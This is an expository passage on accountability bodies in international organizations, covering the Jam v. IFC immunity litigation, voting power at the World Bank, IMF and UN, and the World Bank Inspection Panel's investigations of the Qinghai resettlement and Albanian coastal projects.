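# Independent accountability bodies inside international organizations and their track record

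## Why international organizations have their own accountability bodies

International organizations are institutions that states create by treaty to do work they cannot easily do alone. The World Bank lends for development, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crisis, and the United Nations (UN) runs peacekeeping missions and relief operations. Their decisions can displace a village or reshape a national budget, yet the people affected have few of the remedies they would have against a government. They cannot vote an international organization's leaders out, and treaties and national laws shield it from most lawsuits. Its member governments supervise it, but they also borrow from it, compete for its senior posts and use it in their foreign policy.

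The organizations have set up accountability bodies to fill part of this gap. These are units inside or attached to the organization that examine its conduct and take no orders from management on their findings. Management means the head of the organization and the senior staff who run it day to day. A governing board of member-state representatives sits above management; at the UN, the General Assembly fills this role. The major shareholders are the member states with the largest voting shares or contributions, and so the most influence.

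### Legal immunity and the Jam case

A suit against the International Finance Corporation (IFC) over a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, in western India, tested how far the immunity reaches. The IFC is the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. In 2008 its board approved a $450 million loan for the plant, Tata Mundra, on condition that the Indian company behind it met environmental and social standards. According to *Budha Ismail Jam, et al v. IFC*, a case history by EarthRights International, which represents the plaintiffs, hot water from the cooling system reduced the fish catch, salt water seeped into the groundwater, and coal dust settled on crops and drying fish.

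Local people first went to the IFC's own complaints body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), where a fishworkers' association filed a complaint in 2011. The CAO's 2013 audit found that the IFC had failed to consider the risks to fishing communities and had supervised the project poorly. The IFC rejected most of the findings. In 2015 and again in 2017, the CAO reported that the IFC had still not taken meaningful action. EarthRights's description of the damage is an advocate's account, but the *American Journal of International Law*'s case note, *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), gives the same account of the audit's finding on supervision.

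In April 2015 the residents sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters, because it is immune from suit in India. The IFC replied that it also had absolute immunity in American courts, and that the plaintiffs did not need a court because the CAO gave them "an alternative means of recourse". But the IFC had largely rejected the CAO's findings, and the CAO had no power to compel it to act.

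The legal dispute was over what Congress meant in the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 when it gave these organizations the "same" immunity as foreign governments. In 1945 that immunity was close to absolute. From 1952 the State Department took a narrower view, under which a foreign state is immune for its sovereign acts but not for its commercial ones, and Congress wrote that view into statute in 1976. On February 27, 2019, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that "same" refers to the immunity foreign governments have when someone sues, so the IFC's immunity was no longer absolute. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to encourage organizations to locate in the United States and that suits would now hamper those whose core work is arguably commercial.

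Despite winning that point, the residents lost the case. The commercial exception they relied on applies only if a suit is "based upon" commercial activity, or a connected act, in the United States. In *Budha Ismail Jam, et al. v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), decided that July, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, located the core of the complaint in India, where the plant operated and the injuries occurred. The judges reasoned that paying out the loan would not have been wrongful without the harm in India. They drew on an earlier case in which a traveler bought a rail pass in the United States and was injured at an Austrian station. The sale of the pass had wronged nobody. The plaintiffs objected that they were suing the IFC over its own decisions in Washington, and that another company's acts should not determine whether the IFC was immune. The court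 disagreed but limited its holding to this complaint. The Supreme Court refused a further appeal on April 25, 2022, according to the docket at SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*.

Development loans commonly follow the same pattern, in which the decision is made at headquarters, a borrower builds the project, and the harm occurs in another country. The 2019 ruling therefore allows fewer lawsuits than it first appeared to. The United States government had argued against absolute immunity in 2018, but in September 2019 it asked the court to dismiss the case. This was hardly a reversal, because it had expressed "serious doubts" about the commercial exception from the start. The United States is also a large IFC shareholder, with 16.96 percent of the votes in April 2026, according to the World Bank's *United States* data page.

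The ruling doesn't change the immunity of organizations whose treaties override the 1945 act, which supplies only a default. The IMF's founding charter preserves absolute immunity, and the UN has its own convention. The argument for such immunity is that an organization serving many states cannot do its work under a constant threat of litigation and heavy damages. But immunity can leave people with genuine grievances without adequate recourse. *Jam v. International Finance Corp* cites the cholera epidemic in Haiti, which it links to poor sanitation among UN peacekeepers, as an example of the resulting "accountability gap".

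Some who filed briefs in the Supreme Court argued that even a small risk of liability would push organizations to improve their internal complaint systems. The timing of later events is consistent with that argument but doesn't prove it. In October 2019, eight months after the ruling, a committee of the World Bank Group's board announced an outside review of the IFC's environmental and social accountability and of the CAO's effectiveness. The reviewers reported in August 2020 that the IFC's approach to remedy had been inadequate in many ways, according to EarthRights International.

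### Who governs the World Bank, the IMF and the UN

If courts will not hold these organizations to account, the task falls to their members. The highest authority at the World Bank and the IMF is a Board of Governors, which meets once or twice a year and is usually made up of finance ministers or central bank heads. An Executive Board of 25 directors has day-to-day authority. At the World Bank, the largest members each appoint a director, while groups of countries elect the rest. Votes depend broadly on financial contributions. In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote, so a large member's influence comes more from the share of the budget it pays.

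| Member state | World Bank votes, April 2026 | IMF votes | UN regular budget, 2025–2027 | UN peacekeeping budget, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.98% | 16.50% | 22.00% | 26.14% |
| China | 5.75% | 6.08% | 20.00% | 23.77% |
| Japan | 6.88% | 6.14% | 6.93% | 6.93% |

The World Bank figures come from the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries* and refer to its main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development. Germany follows at the bank with 4.09 percent, then France and the United Kingdom with 3.75 percent each. The UN shares come from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) and the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024).

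The United States holds just under 16 percent of the votes at the World Bank. Amending the Bank's charter takes 85 percent, so the United States can block an amendment alone. It cannot block a loan alone, because half of the votes are enough to approve a project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*. The United States also has a veto over major policy decisions at the IMF.

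Voting shares measure only part of a member's influence. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that American allies tend to get more favorable programs than other countries, and notes that the President of the World Bank has by custom always been a US citizen. China has under 6 percent of the votes, far less than its 17.7 percent share of the world economy. Yet over the past decade its officials have reportedly blocked a World Bank report that recommended reform of state-owned enterprises, and pressed the Bank's staff to raise China's rating in a key publication.

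Member states also have leverage through funding. In April 2026 the IMF was still waiting for the US Congress to approve a 50 percent increase in members' permanent contributions that the members had agreed to in 2023, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026). The United States and China are together responsible for 42 percent of the UN's regular budget and almost half of its peacekeeping budget. In its resolution on the regular budget, the General Assembly urges members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions".

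Governing boards also depend on the people they supervise. According to the IMF, its Managing Director chairs the Executive Board, and the directors work largely from papers that management and staff write. Such a board has good reason to want a source of information that management does not control, though individual members may be less keen when the information concerns a loan they pushed for.

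### Four kinds of body

Accountability bodies differ most in what sets them to work and in what comes out at the end.

| Kind of body | What starts its work | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint investigation | A complaint from people who say a project has harmed them or will | Findings on whether the organization followed its own policies | World Bank Inspection Panel; CAO |
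| Policy evaluation | The evaluators' choice of a topic | A report on how a policy or past lending worked, with recommendations | IMF Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) |
| Internal audit and investigation | A work plan, or a report of suspected misconduct | Audit reports and findings on individual cases | UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) |
| External audit | The regular cycle of financial accounts | An opinion on the accounts and a report to the governing body | A member state's national audit office |

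How an accountability body's cases begin determines what it is likely to miss. The World Bank's board created the Inspection Panel in 1993 to handle complaints about the Bank's public-sector lending, according to the Panel's *About the Inspection Panel*. If the people near a dam do not know that the Bank paid for it, or are afraid to complain, the Panel has no case. It also measures the Bank's conduct against the Bank's own policies, so it could find no fault when staff faithfully followed a bad policy.

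Evaluators can question the policy itself, but their findings tend to come late. The IEO's evaluations have taken about 23 months on average over the past decade, and the office now aims for closer to 18. Internal auditors work closer to daily operations, but also closer to the managers. OIOS, created in 1994, combines audit, inspection, evaluation and investigation in one office and covers peacekeeping missions as well as the Secretariat in New York, according to OIOS's *Who we are*. An external auditor comes from outside the organization and reports to a level above management, but mainly certifies the accounts, which can be accurate even when the decisions they record were bad.

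### Eight features for comparing them

All four kinds of body can be compared on eight features of their rules and powers. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluation Policy of the Independent Evaluation Office* (2025) gives unusually complete information on these features for one body.

1. Who appoints and removes the head. The IMF's Executive Board appoints the IEO's director and can end the appointment at any time.
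2. Length of term and later employment. The director serves six years, which the Board may extend by up to one year in exceptional circumstances but may not renew, and cannot join the Fund's regular staff afterwards. Without such a ban, a director might go easy on a future employer.
3. Budget. The director drafts it in consultation with the Board's members, outside management's own budget process, and the Board approves it.
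4. Power to start an inquiry. The director consults widely and then chooses the topics alone. The office should, however, avoid interfering with current operations, including active loan programs. The Inspection Panel, by contrast, waits for a complaint.
5. Access to documents. Staff must hand over what the IEO asks for, with exceptions for legal advice, personal data and management's "zone of privacy". The Board has the last word in a dispute.
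6. Publication. The office publishes its reports on its own website after the Board has discussed them. Once the director has approved a report, only minor factual corrections are possible.
7. Power to stop or change a decision. The IEO can only recommend. When the Board discusses a recommendation, a member who stays silent counts as agreeing with management's response to it.
8. Follow-up. Within six months management must present a management action plan, its written promise of what it will do about the recommendations that the Board endorsed. The Fund's internal auditors then track progress, and the IEO may comment.

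Rules of this sort establish formal independence. A body is independent in practice if it has examined, reported and published what powerful people wanted left alone. It may avoid awkward subjects despite strong rules, or pursue them under weak rules because its head is stubborn.

An accountability body can be independent from an organization's management, its major shareholders or both. It is independent from management if the officials it examines cannot choose its topics, edit its reports or punish their writers. It is also independent from major shareholders if the most powerful member states cannot do these things through the board, the budget or a private word with the head of the organization. The IEO is independent from management, since no manager can direct its work, but its independence from major shareholders is not secure, because the governments on the Board can dismiss its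 director whenever they choose.

The IEO's safeguards mostly protect it from the Fund's management. Its ban on later employment covers jobs on the Fund's regular staff but doesn't mention posts in member governments. The "zone of privacy" includes confidential communications between the Managing Director and people outside the Fund, so evaluators might not be able to see a finance minister's private letter urging a particular loan. The United States has 16.5 percent of the votes and would need other members' support to remove an IEO director. OIOS, by contrast, is "operationally independent" but works under the authority of the Secretary-General, whose departments it audits. It also reports to the General Assembly, where the largest contributor has one vote among 193.

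## The Inspection Panel and the Qinghai resettlement project, 1999–2000

### Narmada and the 1993 resolution

The World Bank was the first international financial institution to set up an independent complaints body, and it did so after local and international groups fought a dam project in India. In the mid-1980s the Bank began funding the Sardar Sarovar dam and canals on the Narmada River, which involved resettling more than 120,000 people. In 1991 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, asked Bradford Morse, a retired head of the UN Development Programme, to lead an independent review. The Morse Commission reported in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own rules, for example by going ahead without a required environmental assessment. According to the World Bank Inspection Panel's 25th-anniversary history, the commission described "devastating human and environmental consequences". A task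 force led by Willi Wapenhans, a Bank vice president, then criticized an "approval culture" that rewarded staff for pushing through as many projects as possible.

The United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, also applied pressure. A congressional subcommittee heard testimony from people whom Bank projects had harmed. It threatened to cut off the American contribution to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, unless the Bank created an accountability body. The Bank created the Panel partly because of this threat, and in the Qinghai case the American government again disagreed with the Bank's management.

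The Board passed the resolution creating the Panel on September 22, 1993. Some directors feared too many complaints and interference with their own role, so they limited its powers and who could complain. A complaint had to come from at least two people in the borrowing country. The Panel could examine the Bank's conduct but not the borrower's, and it could not impose a remedy. At one director's suggestion, the Board dropped the word "independent" from the Panel's formal title.

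### How a complaint moves through the Bank

The steps below are those in the World Bank Inspection Panel's *The Qinghai Project* (2000), the investigation report on the case.

1. Complaint. Two or more people who believe that a Bank project has harmed them, or could, send the Panel a request. The Panel checks that the rules do not bar it, and registers it.
2. Management response. Management has 21 working days to answer the allegations.
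3. Eligibility. The Panel has another 21 working days to decide whether the complaint and the people making it qualify. It then recommends for or against an investigation.
4. Board authorization. The Board decides, and may order an investigation that the Panel has advised against. The papers become public three days later.
5. Investigation. The Panel has no deadline.
6. Management's reply. The Panel sends its findings to the Board and to management, which has six weeks to recommend what the Bank should do about them.
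7. Board decision. The Board considers both documents and makes the final decision. Three days later they become public.

Under these rules the Panel could not stop a project, and it could not publish its findings until the Board had acted on them. The Panel reported findings but did not recommend remedies, and the directors would also have management's recommendations when they voted.

### Blocked investigations and the 1999 clarification

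The authorization vote gave borrowing governments a chance to prevent an inquiry. They did not use it in the Panel's first case, which concerned a planned dam on the Arun River in Nepal. The Board authorized an investigation, and the Panel found serious faults. In August 1995 the Bank's new president, James Wolfensohn, withdrew support for the project after a separate review had judged it uneconomic.

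Later complainants had less success. When people in Rondônia, in the Brazilian Amazon, complained in 1995, management gave the Board a plan of remedies before the directors had decided whether to investigate, and the directors rejected the Panel's recommendation to investigate. For the Yacyretá dam between Argentina and Paraguay, the Board accepted last-minute action plans instead of an investigation, although it later asked the Panel to review the problems and say whether the plans were adequate. Only two of the first 15 complaints led to investigations. Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's general counsel and one of the Panel's main architects, wrote that an "attitude against investigation whenever it could be avoided" had developed among borrowing countries.

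People disagreed about how to fix the problem. According to *Inspecting the Inspectors* (1998), published by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Bank and the IMF, the general counsel wanted to let management challenge complainants' eligibility and determine whether the Bank or the borrower had caused the harm. Campaigners wanted to give the Panel more discretion.

After 18 months of negotiation, the Board adopted a clarification in 1999 that limited the Panel's eligibility review to who was complaining and whether a Bank project was the source of the alleged harm. The Panel would assess the Bank's compliance with its policies only after the Board had authorized an investigation, so directors no longer had a preliminary verdict to argue over. The Board kept its vote on whether to investigate, but approved all 20 investigations the Panel recommended over the following decade.

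### The resettlement plan

The China Western Poverty Reduction Project produced one of the first complaints under the new rules. The Bank was to lend $160 million toward a $311 million program in Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Qinghai, which management expected to help about 1.7 million people. Of this, $100 million was to come from IDA on easy terms. China was losing its eligibility for such loans because its economy had grown so fast. *World Bank Criticizes Itself* (Sanger and Kahn 2000), in the New York Times, reported that the Board approved the project only days before that eligibility expired.

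The Qinghai part, worth $40 million, would have moved 57,775 poor farmers from steep hillsides in the east of the province to Dulan County, about 450 kilometers west. A new 40-meter dam and 85 kilometers of canals would have irrigated dry land that herders used. The county's population would have more than doubled. Dulan lies in a Tibetan and Mongolian autonomous prefecture, and the Dalai Lama was born in the region. The Panel calculated that the share of Tibetans and Mongols would fall from 36.8 to 20.7 percent in the county, and from 59.5 to 10.8 percent in the townships receiving the settlers.

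Campaigners saw the plan as a way to dilute the Tibetan population with Han Chinese, but a Bank mission in 1998 had put minority nationalities at 58 percent of the people due to move.

The controversy began on April 27, 1999, when the Tibet Information Network, a news service in London, published an article about the plan. On June 18 the International Campaign for Tibet, a Washington advocacy group, filed a *Request for Inspection* (1999) alleging breaches of the Bank's policies on the environment, indigenous peoples and resettlement, among others. The Board approved the whole package six days later. The American and German representatives voted against it, according to *Bank should retract China loan* (2000), a commentary carried by the Canadian campaign group Probe International. But in what the Bank called "an unusual move", the Board agreed that no work would start in Qinghai and no money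 would go there until the directors had considered the results of any Panel review.

A foreign group could represent local people only in exceptional cases, when they had no suitable representative at home. Jim MacNeill, the Canadian environmental adviser who chaired the Panel, later said in *Response to Mallaby's "NGOs Fighting Poverty Hurting the Poor"* that a chain of Tibetan monks had carried the complaint out of Qinghai. The Chinese authorities demanded the complainants' names, which the Panel kept secret. Accepting the International Campaign for Tibet as their representative would have embarrassed China, so on September 9 the Board ordered an investigation on its own authority for the first time. Its official explanation was that a ruling on eligibility would cause delay.

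### What the Panel found

The Panel interviewed almost everyone at the Bank who had worked on the project. In October 1999 it traveled to Qinghai with its own Chinese, Tibetan and Mongolian interpreters, all of whom lived outside China. Chinese officials helped arrange the visit. On April 28, 2000, the Panel reported that management had breached seven policies and substantially complied with the two on dam safety and on paying for work done before a loan's approval.

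| Policy | The Panel's main finding |
|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | Management chose too light a level of scrutiny and accepted a study with no meaningful analysis of alternatives |
| Indigenous peoples | The affected ethnic groups had no development plans of their own |
| Involuntary resettlement | The plan probably missed some of the people it would displace, and lacked the data to judge herders' compensation |
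| Natural habitats | The project would convert large areas, and management lacked the data to rule out the loss of critical habitats |
| Pest management | There was no plan for controlling pests on the new farmland |
| Investment lending | The other breaches cast doubt on whether the project was the best way to reduce poverty |
| Disclosure of information | Key documents reached the public only in June 1999, the month of the Board's vote |

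Many of these failures followed from the project's environmental category. The Bank's policy gave dams, large irrigation schemes and resettlement as examples of category A projects, which need a full environmental assessment. The Qinghai plan contained all three, but in January 1998 the project's team leader chose category B, which needs only a more limited analysis. Nobody involved in the choice had yet visited the place where the settlers would go, and the team assumed that the project would not displace anyone against their will.

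A consultant who then went to Qinghai recommended category A in March 1998. Senior staff disagreed, citing precedents in China, and he told the Panel that he "was not prepared to argue". Part of the difficulty was that a single category A component would have put all three provinces in category A, adding time and cost. The team suggested making Qinghai a separate project, but the country director thought it would be hard to find another slot for China on the Board's agenda. In May 1999, after the plan became controversial, several of the Bank's senior experts told management that the project belonged in category A. One advised management to admit a "well-intentioned" mistake. Management still defended category B in its formal response that July.

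The consultation was also poor. The surveyors questioned none of the estimated 2,411 herders who crossed the site with their animals twice a year, although these herders made up 60 percent of the people the project would displace. The surveys on which management relied covered only three Tibetan households in the whole resettlement area. Respondents had to give their names, and officials often filled in the forms or watched while someone else did. Management described this as a common weakness of such surveys in China, but the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had insisted on confidential interviews in the same province and had got them.

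The Panel's team made unannounced visits and slipped away from its official hosts in the evenings to talk to people. The team described a "climate of fear". In Xining, the provincial capital, a friendly crowd scattered on learning who the visitors were. Some people who criticized the project in private had earlier attended tape-recorded meetings where others praised it. The Panel acknowledged that this was not a scientific sample and that it had also heard many favorable comments. In the farmers' home villages, it saw an urgent need for help, and most people it interviewed wanted to go. It accepted that their move was voluntary, although many knew little about the desert conditions and salty soil they would face.

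### What staff said about pressure

The staff interviews show how these problems got through the Bank's internal checks. Senior staff told the World Bank Inspection Panel several times that team leaders were under heavy pressure to finish projects on schedule and would not let safeguard policies, the Bank's rules for protecting people and the environment, delay them. The specialists who applied those policies were often paid partly from the budgets of the projects they reviewed, and one senior official said they "don't want to bite the hand that feeds them".

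During the social review in September 1998, an expert on indigenous peoples warned the team leader that Qinghai was the most problematic part of the project and asked to see the social assessment. He replied that the timetable was tight and that he trusted her review "would not require additional review time". She left the unit two months later. A consultant who had just joined the Bank and had no background in China took over the job of recommending approval of the social plans. The Panel did not blame him, but thought the Bank had asked too much of him when more experienced people were available.

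Several staff members told the Panel that "in China things are done differently". Management made a similar argument in writing, citing the country's "political and social systems". The Panel found nothing in the policies that allowed a lower standard for a particular country.

None of these statements is evidence of a threat from Beijing, but the New York Times' *China resettlement plan killed by World Bank’s rich nations* (2000) said the report strongly implied that China had intimidated managers into hurrying the approval. The approaching end of China's access to IDA loans is a simpler explanation for the haste, and managers did not need to be intimidated to want to please one of their most important borrowers.

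### The leak and management's proposal

The Panel submitted its report in confidence. *Panel Delivers China Report* (World Bank Inspection Panel, 2000) said the report would be made public only after management had replied and the Board had met. Management had six weeks to reply, ending on June 9. Five days later, a news report at Global Policy Forum (2000), a site that follows international institutions, said Beijing had asked the Bank to delay its reply by another week while the two sides talked. Sixty members of the US Congress wrote to Wolfensohn asking him to publish the Panel's report before the Board's decision, according to Global Policy Forum.

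Somebody leaked the Panel's report. The Financial Times published the main findings on June 23 in *World Bank ‘broke rules’ in Tibet land plan* (2000), and opponents of the project gave the New York Times a copy of the report a few days later. The directors therefore had to decide in early July, after the findings were public. Normally, the public would have read them only after the vote.

Wolfensohn took management's side. In a private letter to the Board, which Sanger and Kahn quoted, he accused the Panel of trying to push the Bank toward "a literal and mechanistic interpretation of its rules". His formal answer, the World Bank's *Management Report and Recommendation in Response to the Inspection Panel Investigation Report*, was more conciliatory. Management now agreed to treat the Qinghai component as category A and conceded that it should have done more to protect confidentiality and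 involve local people. It proposed $2.125 million of new studies and consultations over 12 to 15 months. Work on the ground would wait for the results, apart from preparations for a small pilot.

Management rejected some of what the Panel had called for. It did not want a full study of alternatives, which it said planners had already explored over several years, and it proposed one development plan for all the ethnic groups instead of five. It estimated that doing everything the Panel's findings implied would cost $3.07 million and take 15 to 18 months. The difference from its own proposal was less than $1 million and about three months, small for a $40 million project. More importantly, management would inform the directors of the outcome of the studies but would not ask them to vote on the project again.

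### The Board's discussion in July 2000

The Board met on July 6 and 7. The New York Times reported that the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, among others, wanted management to bring the project back for a new vote in 12 to 15 months. Canada also wanted a second vote. O'Leary (2000), in *Statement read by Terrie O'Leary, World Bank Executive Director for Canada*, reluctantly offered to accept a consensus that guaranteed full compliance with the Bank's policies, but said she would otherwise oppose paying out the money.

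China would not accept a second vote on a loan the Board had already approved. The meeting was deadlocked for seven hours, and the stalemate ended after Premier Zhu Rongji reportedly intervened from Europe, according to the South China Morning Post's *Breaking the bank*. Once it was clear that China and Wolfensohn lacked the votes to avoid the condition, China withdrew its request and said it would pay for the Qinghai component itself.

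The World Bank announced in *China to Implement Qinghai Component of the China Western Poverty Reduction Project* (2000) that a majority of directors had not agreed to adopt management's recommendations as they stood. China's director, Zhu Xian, told the Board that the Bank's policies had been interpreted by some members "to an extreme and used for political purposes". He complained that their opposition had deprived the Bank of a chance to help some of the poorest people in the world.

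### The Panel's influence and America's

On one reading, the Panel stopped a project that both a powerful borrower and the Bank's president wanted. The sequence of events gives this some support. The United States opposed the loan in June 1999 and lost. It was still opposed in July 2000, and this time a majority rejected management's terms. The most important change in between was that the directors had the Panel's report, which gave governments a reason to object without taking a position on Tibet. O'Leary told her colleagues that Canada's concern was the Bank's own diligence and accountability. However, she had favored category A from the beginning, so the Panel confirmed a view of the project she already held.

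The other reading is that the Panel succeeded because the largest shareholder already opposed the project. The Clinton administration had tried to stop it, and American opposition made it harder for the Board to release the Qinghai money in 1999. If the Board had released it, construction could have begun before the Panel reported. In the earlier Rondônia and Yacyretá cases, the Board had been satisfied with management's promises of remedies. In July 2000 management offered a far more detailed plan for Qinghai than it had a year before, and the directors might well have accepted it without determined opposition from rich countries.

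Neither explanation is sufficient alone. The United States could not defeat the loan without other members' votes, and the Panel had no vote. Most likely, the Panel's findings helped a powerful minority become a majority. But the two votes were on different questions, and a year of protests and press coverage separated them, so it is impossible to measure how much the report contributed. MacNeill claimed only that the report "did play a part".

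The case is good evidence that the Panel was independent of management. The Panel examined a project that the president was defending, contradicted him on most of the important points and kept its witnesses' names from the Chinese government. The case is much weaker evidence of independence from the major shareholders, because the findings suited the United States, the largest of them. Testing that independence would require a case in which the Panel criticized a project that the United States was determined to save.

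Zhu Xian's complaint about politics was aimed at other governments, and does not show that the Panel had tailored its findings to please them. The Panel had cleared management on two policies and accepted that the farmers' move was voluntary. In a later investigation of the Bujagali dam in Uganda, where environmental groups had also complained, it found that management had complied with most of the significant policies. MacNeill pointed this out in answer to a journalist who thought that Western campaigners had captured the Bank. He was defending his own record, but the Bujagali result is evidence against the idea that the Panel simply endorsed such groups' complaints. The political economist Robert Wade, who had reconstructed the Bank's decisions for the Panel's Qinghai inquiry, judged the affair more harshly. He titled his later article *Accountability gone wrong* and described "the US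 government in a fight over China" (Wade 2009).

### After China withdrew

The case led Wolfensohn to strengthen the Bank's environment department, a change the World Bank Inspection Panel calls the first major restructuring to result from one of its investigations. The Gansu and Inner Mongolia parts of the project went ahead, according to Probe International (2000).

The complainants in Qinghai had gained less than the headlines suggested. China said it would carry out the resettlement "in its own way" and gave neither a timetable nor a number of settlers. During the Bank's involvement, the environmental study had helped reduce the planned number from more than 100,000 to about 60,000. A commentary carried by Global Policy Forum in July 2000 warned that China might return to a larger scheme, but this was a forecast and does not show how many people eventually moved.

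The Tibet specialist Gabriel Lafitte, whom the Chinese authorities had arrested in 1999 while he was interviewing people in the area, said in the Bretton Woods Project's *China project shakes Bank* that the Bank's "ham-fisted interventions" had seriously compromised Tibetan diplomacy. He did not regard the outcome as a triumph. China's withdrawal also freed it from the conditions management had attached to the loan, including the new environmental study and confidential consultations. The herders could not complain to the Panel about what China did next, because the Panel hears complaints only about projects the Bank finances.

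## The Inspection Panel and the Albanian coastal project, 2007–2009

In the Qinghai case, the Bank's managers mostly disputed how strictly the Panel read the Bank's policies. In Albania, they gave the Panel false information about what they had told the Board.

### The project and the demolitions in Jale

In June 2005 the Board approved a $38.56 million project on the Albanian coast, of which IDA was to lend about $17.5 million. The project was mainly meant to produce a land-use plan for the southern coast, a largely unspoiled stretch of the Mediterranean with good prospects for tourism. It also provided equipment to the Construction Police, who enforced the building laws.

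People throughout Albania had built without permits since the fall of communism, and the government had been demolishing such buildings since 2001. According to the World Bank Inspection Panel's investigation report of November 2008, residents of Jale, a small bay on the southern coast, could not get permits because the area had no approved plan. Some of their families had lived there for almost 300 years. Most of those who later complained had applied to legalize their houses under a 2006 law and were still waiting for an answer.

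On April 3, 2007, residents received demolition notices. They appealed within the five days allowed and got court dates of April 17 or later. The Construction Police arrived on April 17 without waiting for the hearings, and over five days they wholly or partly demolished 15 buildings belonging to nine families. Witnesses remembered a police official telling the residents that they would soon "be eating with a silver spoon" because a big World Bank project was coming.

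The project's coordinator, Jamarber Malltezi, worked for the Albanian government and was the prime minister's son-in-law. Three weeks before the demolitions, he wrote to the Construction Police and other officials on the project's letterhead. He enclosed aerial photographs that the project had paid for and asked for action against illegal building "as fast as possible". On April 10 the police replied with a list that included 16 buildings in Jale. After the demolitions, the minister of public works told parliament that they were "a must because of the World Bank project in the area".

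Malltezi sent copies of the letters to the Bank's project team on April 20, while the police were still at work. In early May the Bank sent a fact-finding mission, which met his unit and the police but interviewed none of the families. The mission's report left out the letters, although the mission's leader had received them, but it recommended that the government suspend demolitions and arrange compensation. One manager who reviewed the findings objected that the Bank had only "hearsay" evidence of real hardship. The Bank drafted a press release on the affair but never issued it.

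The families complained to the Panel in July 2007. They argued that the Bank had broken its resettlement policy, which requires help for people who lose their homes because of a Bank project, even if they have no legal title. In September management replied that the demolitions "were not linked to the Project directly or indirectly". It did not mention Malltezi's letter or the photographs.

### The agreement that did not exist

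Management had decided before the 2005 vote that the resettlement policy did not cover the demolitions, because the government's program was older than the project. But the project appraisal document, which the directors rely on when they vote on a loan, stated that the government had agreed to stop removing buildings until it had rules for identifying and helping vulnerable people.

In fact, the government had refused. The World Bank Administrative Tribunal's judgment in *BF v. International Bank for Reconstruction and Development* (2010), a case brought by a former country director, gives the fullest account of how the false sentence reached the Board. On March 20, 2005, the Bank's lawyer for Albania wrote to a colleague that the government would not freeze demolitions. On April 14, a manager circulated draft wording that said the government had agreed to do so. Several recipients knew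 this was false, but none appears to have reacted, and the project's team leader copied the sentence into the final document.

On June 20, the day before the vote, two executive directors issued statements welcoming the supposed halt. That evening a member of the project team pointed out the error. At 11:59 p.m. the team leader circulated a revised opening speech that included a correction, but left the correction out when reading the speech to the Board the next day. During the meeting a third director asked about the government's commitments, and management still did not correct the record.

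Nobody has established who removed the correction. The former country director said her vice president had deleted it, but the Bank's investigators noted an allegation that the director herself had ordered the omission. The tribunal did not settle the question.

The Panel asked about the agreement when it visited Albania in September 2007. The project team replied that the sentence was a mistake, that management had told the Board so before the vote, and that someone had then forgotten to correct the public version. As proof, the team gave the Panel a copy of the speech with the correction in it. The Panel was surprised that management's written response had not mentioned any of this, but accepted the explanation.

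The Panel found that the project files contradicted the explanation. Members of the May 2007 fact-finding mission had treated the government's promise as real and worried that the demolitions violated it. They would have had no reason to do so if management had already told the Board in 2005 that there was no promise. The Panel therefore asked for the transcript of the Board meeting and discovered that nobody had read the correction aloud. The staff who had attended could not remember what had happened.

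In March 2008 the Panel's chairman, Werner Kiene, shared these findings with senior management before the investigation was over, which was unprecedented. Senior managers described the events as misjudgments and promised to be open with the Panel from then on. But on September 2 management sent the Board a correction deleting the sentence, saying it had been "inadvertently included". Management added that the Panel "has been informed of the error", although the Panel had learned only from the transcript that the Board had never heard the correction.

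### The legal note and the chairman's memo

After the September correction raised questions on the Board, the Bank's president, Robert Zoellick, asked the acting general counsel, Scott White, to review how it had come about. White interviewed 20 staff members and blamed confusion, inexperience, staff turnover and holidays. His legal note is dated November 7, 2008, more than three weeks before the directors received the Panel's report. Fox News' *World Bank Spent More Than a Year Covering Up Destruction* described the note as an effort to blunt the Panel's conclusions and reported that White did not consider whether someone had deliberately suppressed the correction.

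In the note, White found inaccuracies in the September correction and criticized the way senior managers had cleared it, as the World Bank Administrative Tribunal's *BM v. International Bank for Reconstruction and Development* (2011) records. He also concluded that nobody was "clearly accountable" for the accuracy of appraisal documents. The timing still helped management, because the directors discussed its lawyer's explanation on November 11, before they had seen the Panel's.

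The Board received the Panel's report on December 1, along with a six-page memo in which Kiene called the investigation one of the most difficult in the Panel's history. The memo included allegations that staff had willfully misrepresented facts, withheld information and received coaching before their interviews, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank falls foul of Inspection Panel*. Kiene wrote that if the Panel had relied on management's assertions, the investigation "might not have gone forward".

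Management clearly misinformed the Panel, but it is less clear how much of this was deliberate. The Bank's own investigators later reported no "willful or conscious intent to mislead", though they admitted that doubts about the reliability of staff testimony had limited their findings. The false copy of the speech could have been an innocent mistake. The correction did exist in a draft, and the team leader and several managers had been replaced shortly before the Panel's visit, so their successors may have mistaken the draft for the final speech. The omission of Malltezi's letter from the September 2007 response is harder to explain innocently, because members of the project team had received a copy in April and the team contributed to that response.

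### How the Panel discovered the deception

The Panel had sources that management did not control. Its case study, *Peeling the Onion* (2009), lists meetings with the complainants, field interviews, press reports and information from third parties alongside the Bank's records. The families gave the Panel photographs and told it what officials had said during the demolitions. Newspapers had reported on Malltezi's role and his family connection, and the minister's statement was in the parliamentary record. Management had cited blocked beach access as one reason for the demolitions, but in Jale the Panel saw that the houses had stood inside their own fences and had not blocked access.

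This evidence gave the Panel good reason to doubt management's denial and to search the files for a connection. But the villagers could not have known what managers had told the Board in Washington. The Panel needed internal records to find that out, and it was fortunate that staff had left two incompatible accounts of the same agreement. When the IMF's evaluators could not obtain some of the documents on the euro area loans, they had no comparable witnesses.

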